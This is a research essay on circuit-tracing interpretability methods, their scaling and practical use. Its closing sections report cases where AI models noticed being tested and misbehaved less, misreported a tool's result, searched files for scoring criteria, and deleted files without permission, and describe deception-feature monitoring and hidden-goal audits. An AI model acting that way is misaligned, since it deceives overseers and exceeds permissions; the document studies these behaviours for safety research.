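Frozen attention explains some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. The graph attributes this mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because recognising it affected the answer by changing where the model attended. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

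Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill in the missing part. An attention head computes a score from the residual streams at two positions: the current token and the token it might attend to. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ)

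Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the current token, bⱼ and vⱼ are the same for feature j at the other token, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. The full formula also has terms for constants and reconstruction errors. Researchers can rank the feature pairs by size to see which ones made the head attend where it did.

On the World War II question, they found heads that tend to attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active, and more strongly when the current token has features that call for a multiple-choice answer. As a made-up example, suppose the "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 and the head's constant tendency adds 0.4 per unit of activation. That contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the attention score. If a "multiple choice" feature on the current token has an activation of 2 and the weight for the pair is 0.5, the pair adds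 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0, which raises the score to 4.2.

Kamath and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to the other options, and report that the experiments supported it. They couldn't explain how those features arise, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. So the method explains one more step, but not how Haiku knows when the war ended.

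In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads seemed to play the same roles when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23, which suggests that the mechanism covers more than one kind of question.

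These explanations take a lot of computation. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 feature pairs to consider for each head. Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. A transcoder feature can influence another feature several layers later, and that influence can pass through any one head in each layer or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer, five layers allow 13⁵ routes, or about 370,000, even if we ignore the choice of token positions. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

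Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt in question, a problem that researchers had adopted transcoders partly to avoid. Explaining attention on one prompt this way therefore makes it harder to draw conclusions about other prompts.

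The list of pairs also doesn't directly show why a head attended to one token instead of another. Tokens compete for a head's attention. In the web-address rule that Friedman and colleagues found, for example, "twitter" switches off a feature by drawing attention away from "://". Kamath and colleagues have to inspect the scores at other positions by hand to find such effects. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads across many texts, much as researchers already do for features.

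Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for names it recognises suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works only if the researcher already suspects which comparison will be informative.

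### Weights that hold on every prompt

Transcoders offer a possible way back to a general explanation, because some of the weights between features are the same on every prompt. For a source feature s and a later target feature t, Ameisen and colleagues compute a virtual weight:

V = (sum of the vectors that s writes in the layers before t reads) · eₜ

where eₜ is, as before, the list of weights with which t reads the residual stream. A complete table of virtual weights would be a kind of wiring diagram for the replacement model, although it would leave out everything that passes through attention.

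In practice, interference obscures the meaningful connections in the diagram. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. For example, two random unit vectors in a 2,048-dimensional stream typically have a dot product of about 0.02, positive or negative. But if a feature were compared with a million random vectors, about 60 of the dot products would exceed 0.088 in magnitude by chance. Ten meaningful connections of that size would be hard to distinguish from the accidental ones.

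Ameisen and colleagues saw this with a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights linked it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear connection with games. They therefore corrected the weights using data on which features are active together:

corrected weight = V × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

E stands for the average over many tokens of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, with each token weighted by the activation of the target. Here are three made-up sources for the same target:

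| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 |

B has the largest virtual weight but is never active at the same time as the target, so the correction removes it. For the game feature, the correction removed many connections to unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

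Source C has a tiny virtual weight but ranks first because it is so active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The correction also handles suppression badly. If a source always prevents the target from becoming active, the two are never active together and the corrected weight is zero. The link from familiar names to "can't answer" would be hard to find this way.

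The correction also changes what the weights mean. A virtual weight applies to any input, while a corrected weight describes the texts that researchers used to compute the averages. A prompt written to get around a model's safety training might activate two features that ordinary text never activates together. The virtual weight between them would then matter, even though the corrected weight is zero.

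Ameisen and colleagues describe the "North Star" of circuit research as an object whose parts and connections are interpretable and valid on all inputs. They say attribution graphs fall short of this, and that outside narrow domains they have mostly found the connections between features hard to understand.

### From one sum to ten thousand

Their best example of a general explanation comes from addition. It began with the graph for 36 + 59, which has separate paths for the size of the answer and its last digit. In the last-digit path, a "lookup table" feature connects the 6 and the 9 to features for sums ending in 5.

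Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. It also suppressed the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. This supports the division into separate paths.

The researchers then ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they plotted its activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers. A feature for sums near 92 would appear as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 would appear as a grid of dots.

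They also computed the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of these prompts. Limiting the domain removed most of the interference, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, the features for answers ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The graph for 36 + 59 was one instance of a more general arrangement.

There is even a mathematical reason to expect lookup features. The input to a feature is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Call it f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), with the threshold included, so that the feature is active when f is positive. It follows that

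f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore can't produce a correct feature for the sum, and the model needs an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses its lookup feature for 6 + 9 in prompts that don't ask for a sum. The feature was active just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to predict the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

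Addition is an unusually favourable case. The researchers could test every sum in the range and already knew what a feature for arithmetic might look like. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so nobody could plot a feature about refusing requests over all of them. The addition results are good evidence that a per-prompt graph can lead to a general explanation, but the researchers generalised mostly by testing the 10,000 other sums.

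### What a guarantee costs

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a 1990s method that starts from a single input and produces a rule that provably holds for others. The method allows the input's values to vary slightly and checks whether the network's answer could change anywhere in that range. If the answer can't change, the method widens the range and checks again.

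Craven's five-input network, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, shows how this works. When x1, x2 and x3 are true and the others are false, the total is 5. Letting x4 take either value doesn't change the total. Letting x5 vary too can lower the total to 1, which keeps the output on. Letting x3 vary as well can lower it to −3, which turns the output off, so the check fails. The resulting rule is "x1, x2 and x3 are true". Letting x3 vary before x5 would have given a different rule, "x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false".

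For a network with hidden units, Thrun assumes that some input in the range gives the opposite answer. He then works forwards and backwards through the layers, narrowing the range of values each unit could take under that assumption. If a range becomes empty, no such input exists, which proves the rule.

He tested this on a network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm, using it to decide which positions would avoid hitting the table. One example led to a rule that needed only upper limits on two joint angles (90.5° and 27.3°) and covered 17.1% of all configurations. This is an excellent result for a single example. But rules became much narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions:

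| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun's text gives 11 as the number of rules needed for half the configurations, which doesn't fit these figures.) He pointed out that no finite number of such rules would cover everything, because the boundary is curved. He also doubted that arbitrary networks have compact and accurate rule sets, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". So even though he started from one example, the problem of size returned when he tried to cover all the inputs.

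An attribution graph matches the original model on one prompt, but it has no equivalent of Thrun's range. The method doesn't show how far the prompt can change before the explanation fails.

Researchers have also tried to get guarantees from explanations of transformers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is short. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 63 gets about 40 times as much as 60.

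They then used this explanation to prove how accurate the models are over all 16.8 million possible inputs. A proof that uses more of the explanation needs less computation, but guarantees a lower accuracy:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Only the model's answers | About 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separation between where the head attends and what it copies | About 34 million | 95.3% |
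| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is fewer than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof relies more on the explanation alone, which is only approximately true. The proven accuracy tended to be higher for models that the explanation fit more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs for testing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers found by other methods.

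The gap comes from having to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten parts of a model each have an unexplained error of 0.1. If the errors are random and independent, they typically add up to about 0.3, but without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for 1.0. Gross and colleagues found that bounding the errors in several matrices separately made the total bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They call this a key obstacle, and their model had only one layer. The errors in a replacement model for Haiku are much larger and pass through many more layers.

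### When one prompt is enough

A per-prompt explanation suits questions about something the model has already done. Haiku gave 95 as the answer to 36 + 59, and its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph shows a different procedure, so someone auditing that answer would learn that the explanation was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which the model worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result to fit, and one such case is enough to show that this can happen.

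One graph can help a developer debug a model by suggesting why it made a mistake, but to fix the cause, the developer also needs to know whether the same mechanism produces similar mistakes on other prompts. That is a behaviour-level claim, which the developer can test with more prompts and interventions, as Anthropic's researchers did for addition.

Showing that a behaviour is absent is much harder, because a single exception would disprove the claim. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, and that failing to find a problem is only modest evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and examines a prompt on which that goal would affect the answer. If the method reveals such a goal a quarter of the time and never gives a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the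 probability only to 7.7%.

Ten clean results would lower it to about 0.6% if the method's failures were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. A goal that worked by changing where the model attends could stay hidden on all ten prompts. The auditor would also need to choose prompts that bring out the goal, which is hard without knowing what the goal is.

A guarantee about average performance wouldn't rule out rare failures either. In the experiment with four numbers, a proven accuracy of 95.3% allows wrong answers on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A model that misbehaved on only a few inputs could easily reach that accuracy. Researchers can test every input to a model that small, but not to a language model.

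## Have the methods kept working on larger models, and are they used?

Researchers have run circuit methods on much larger models since 2023, but they have usually explained only a few behaviours in each one. The methods have had some practical use. In two safety reports Anthropic published in early 2026, an attribution graph helped answer one important question, while simpler tools provided most of the other analysis of the models' internals.

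### The models so far

Early circuits in language models explained narrow tasks in GPT-2 Small. One was the Greater-Than circuit, and Wang and colleagues found another that identifies a sentence's indirect object. DeepMind then analysed Chinchilla, a model more than 500 times as large. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe that study in their critique of the field, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

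After Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025, several organisations tried them on small open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported the joint results, including Hanna and Mueller's study of ambiguous sentences. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to a model that takes pictures as well as text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4.6, describes a graph for that commercial model, which is much newer than Haiku.

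| Year | Model | Parameters | Method | Behaviour explained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 Small | 0.1 billion | Patching by hand | Greater-Than | Hanna, Liu and Variengien |
| 2023 | GPT-2 Small | 0.1 billion | Patching by hand | Finding the indirect object | Wang and colleagues |
| 2023 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | Circuit analysis by hand | Answering multiple-choice questions | DeepMind |
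| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Attribution graphs | Capitals, addition, rhymes and others | Anthropic |
| 2025 | Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | Attribution graphs | Capitals | Hanna and colleagues |
| 2025 | Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | Feature circuits | Reading ambiguous sentences | Hanna and Mueller |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Neuron circuits | Verb agreement, capitals | Arora and colleagues |
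| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not public | Attribution graphs | Misreporting a tool's result | Anthropic |
| 2026 | Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | Attribution graphs | Recognising planets, sums shown as pictures | Yang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen-3, five sizes | 0.6 to 14 billion | Attribution graphs | Choosing "a" or "an", rhyming | Hanna and Ameisen |

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is the largest model in the table with a public size and one of the earliest, but the study of it explained only part of how it did one task in one format. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, DeepMind's researchers spent months of intensive work on it and found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in the task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those neurons did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

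The same is true of the later rows. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their Haiku graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Choosing between "a" and "an", the task studied in a model with 14 billion parameters, is about as narrow as Greater-Than, the task studied in GPT-2 Small. The explained share of a model's behaviour has probably fallen since 2023, because larger models can do far more and researchers have still explained only a small number of behaviours in each.

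### One method, five sizes

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether larger models plan more, meaning that the models settle on a later word and choose the words before it to fit. They applied the same method to five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. This comparison is more controlled than a table of different models and methods, which can't show what happens as a model grows.

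In the "accountant" task, 105 of the 458 examples needed "an". All five models were good at predicting "a", the more common article. The two smallest never predicted "an", while the largest predicted it in more than 80% of the examples that needed it. In a similar task, the models had to continue a story about animals with "there is" or "there are". Those with fewer than 8 billion parameters could do the subtraction, but when one animal was left they mostly failed to use "is" and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

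The graphs suggest why the middle-sized models fail. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer features for the planned word were active when the model wrongly predicted "a" than when it correctly predicted "an". The smallest models seldom had any such features active, and the largest had many whether its prediction was right or wrong. So the mechanism seems to appear before it works reliably, which researchers couldn't have learned from the error rates alone.

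The results for rhyme were more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets and asked for the second. The largest model's lines rhymed about 60% of the time. They built graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model, and in the larger models found a readable circuit:

1. Near the end of the second line, features for the approaching line ending become active.
2. These make the model attend to the end of the first line.
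3. Features there for the sound of the rhyme activate similar features in the second line, which promote a rhyming word.

To test this, they suppressed the rhyme features on the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't fit the new rhyme any better than the original words had, so there was little sign of the planning that Anthropic had reported in some of Haiku's poems.

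A third task required choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and no model used "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. On the task with animals, they found planning features mainly for small numbers, and it is unclear whether the models lack them for larger numbers or the transcoders missed them. This uncertainty affects any comparison between model sizes.

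The experiments show that attribution graphs can still give testable explanations at 14 billion parameters, at least for simple tasks, but they don't show how the size of an explanation grows with model size. For every model, the researchers limited the graph to the 7,500 most influential features, because they thought the rest were unlikely to matter and larger graphs fit poorly in memory. If a model needed more features, its graph would be less complete rather than larger. The transcoders also had 163,840 features per layer at every model size, which may be enough for the smallest model but too few for the largest.

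Building a graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest, so computing time was not the obstacle. Hanna and Ameisen say that circuit research on open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, and that feature circuits are rarer because few open transcoders exist for large models. Training transcoders is the step that takes the most compute. The researchers also kept to simple tasks because these models struggle with complex planning, so the comparison can't show whether the method would work on harder behaviour in a more capable model.

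### What other groups found

The replications are good evidence that the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's own models or code. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. EleutherAI wrote a library separate from *circuit-tracer*, and Goodfire built its own version for the Greater-Than study.

Many of the original findings reappeared in other models. On a version of the Dallas prompt, Gemma-2-2B had both a path through Texas and a direct one, as Haiku did. Hanna and Mueller studied fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the start of the next clause. Llama-3.2-1B had features for the end of a clause, and changing them altered how the model continued the sentence.

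But the mechanisms were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, because the models were small. The groups also found problems that better software wouldn't fix. In many cases, error nodes blocked the path they wanted to trace. Features can also break up a structure that the model represents as a whole. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition show separate lookup features instead. Both descriptions can give the right sum on every prompt, but a reader of the graphs wouldn't discover the helix.

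A similar doubt applies to rhymes. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the full "-ent" sound. The models may be combining several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into several features.

### Adding pictures

Yang and colleagues extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which turns each picture into 256 tokens and processes them together with the text. They trained a transcoder for each layer on both text and pictures, and used *circuit-tracer* to build the graphs, again with at most 7,500 features.

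When they showed the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", they found visual features for Mars in the middle layers. When they suppressed these and activated the corresponding features from a graph for a picture of Earth, the output changed to match. They also suggest that the model answers "five" for a hand with six fingers because strong features for an ordinary hand promote "five" and outweigh the features that could count the fingers.

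These results are less secure than the Qwen-3 ones. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions in a model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, and judged the changes by inspection, so the experiments directly support claims about the replacement model but not about the original. Yang and colleagues also say that the amount of human effort required makes circuits difficult to evaluate quantitatively.

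The method was also slow. A graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on one H100 processor, even though the model is much smaller than the largest Qwen-3 model. Finding the texts and pictures that activate the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took another 20 hours of processor time. Experts then read the features and grouped them by hand, because the researchers consider human-annotated circuits the most accurate and interpretable kind. Automatic grouping may have improved for simple text prompts, but it had not replaced experts here.

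### When simpler detectors win

A method can run on larger models without being useful, and Craven and Shavlik complained in 1999 that rule extraction had had little impact. Researchers do use attribution graphs, and people had generated more than 7,000 of them on the website Neuronpedia by the time of the joint replications. It is harder to show that the graphs or their features help with a task that people would want done anyway.

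In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test for sparse autoencoders. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to tell from a model's activations whether a user wanted help with something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some test prompts used unfamiliar tricks to get around safety training. Others contained harmful-looking text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals.

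They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the ordinary linear probe won:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| One sparse autoencoder feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts |
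| About 20 features | Good on familiar prompts, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Significantly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts |

The last row suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap between the feature-based detectors and the ordinary probe. The features did help the researchers find accidental differences between their datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a range of other datasets, reporting that features sometimes beat simple methods on individual datasets but that adding them to a collection of simple methods didn't consistently help. Simple methods could also find the accidental patterns.

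Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. Smith and colleagues say that their own experiment alone wouldn't have justified this, but that several other groups had found similar results on different tasks. They also say it is hard to tell lasting faults from ones that researchers could fix.

The experiment is evidence against using features as detectors, but it didn't test circuits. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, whereas a researcher might build an attribution graph because nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues are also pessimistic about transcoders because these use similar dictionaries. That is reasonable, since a circuit can't include a concept that its dictionary has lost, but their evidence comes from a different task.

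### The case against the programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole search for mechanisms should get fewer resources, mainly because any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave things out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and a person can take in roughly a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. They argue that the omissions will tend to be the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

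This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against an explanation of a single output. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer because feature labels already omit exceptions such as the one for "short".

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, from pictures of what activates a neuron to sparse autoencoders, and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Some of these methods, such as maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier, were not attempts to find circuits, and the list omits attribution graphs. They also write that Google DeepMind had deprioritized mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but at that point it had announced this only for sparse autoencoders.

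They would start instead from patterns across many neurons that correspond to a broad trait, such as honesty, and adjust those patterns directly. They call this representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. They defend it by pointing out that nobody predicts the weather by following every molecule, or studies living things starting from subatomic particles.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from biology. Biologists work at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and each level helps with different problems. Lindsey and colleagues agree that much of what people know about language models comes from observing the models' behavior. But some questions are hard to settle that way, such as whether a model really plans or only seems to. In the couplets, for example, a successful rhyme looks the same whether or not the model planned it.

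This reply shows that researchers can use circuits to answer questions that observation leaves open, but not that finding circuits is worth the effort. That part of the critique depends on practical results.

### Google DeepMind's change of emphasis

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's team went further than it had in the spring, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now prefers to choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

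Google DeepMind gives several reasons. Progress towards reverse-engineering had been disappointing, and the reconstruction error of learned dictionaries showed no sign of disappearing. Models can also compensate when researchers switch off a part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The most important behaviours now often involve long chains of reasoning and many actions.

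That last reason involves a kind of scaling that didn't arise with the 1990s methods, in which tasks get longer even if the model stays the same size. A standard attribution graph explains one output token, but an agent's decision to delete a file may depend on thousands of tokens that it wrote earlier. Explaining that decision could take many graphs, and somebody would have to choose which tokens to explain.

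The team still considers ambitious research one bet among several, and it recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to judging interpretability by measurable tasks. It argues that methods that look inside a model need extra resources and then have to compete with methods that don't look inside, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains little. This is a fair worry about research whose purpose is understanding. But Google DeepMind allows tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting what an intervention will do, and a good circuit should do well on those.

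### What developers used

Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. Without needing a circuit, researchers made a steering vector (a direction in the model's activations) for this awareness and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features didn't work better.

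In February 2026, an attribution graph was more useful for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's researchers had given the model a maths problem and a tool that returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was deliberately misreporting the result.

The graph showed two competing paths. In one, the model attended to the tool's result, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. In the other, it attended to an earlier part of the prompt, where it had already worked out the answer and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. The second path prevailed, so the false report seems to have come from the model's own calculation, not from an intention to deceive.

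The explanation here came mostly from a circuit, because the features alone had suggested the wrong one. The graph also shows progress since 2025, when frozen attention would often have hidden this kind of step. But the graph explains only how the wrong number got into the report. Anthropic used simpler evidence for what happened next. Features for deception became active after the model had written 491, and an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, described the answer as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model recognised afterwards that its report was misleading.

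Other investigations in the same report relied on simpler tools. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. A feature for Russia became active on the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers also used the activation oracle on this conversation and four others, involving different languages, and found signs of the inferred language long before the model used it. This shows when the model guessed the language but not which combination of words led to the guess, which a circuit might have helped identify.

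In April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Its list of recurring methods for studying the model's internals includes sparse autoencoder features, steering vectors and written descriptions of activations, but not attribution graphs. In some cases the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. These estimates resemble the last set of edges in an attribution graph, without the steps leading to them.

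The largest application was monitoring during training. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and a program flagged transcripts in which any of them was unusually active. Claude helped sort the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched its files for the criteria it would be scored on. Features suit this job because a program can check them on every token of a long transcript, whereas building and reading a graph for each token would take far too long.

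Anthropic also investigated why Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action, then had the model continue while they strengthened or weakened different directions in its activations. Directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely. Features for breaking rules also made them more likely in some contexts, but in others they seemed to make the model more aware of the problem, so that it became cautious or refused. A reader couldn't have predicted the effect of such a feature from its label alone.
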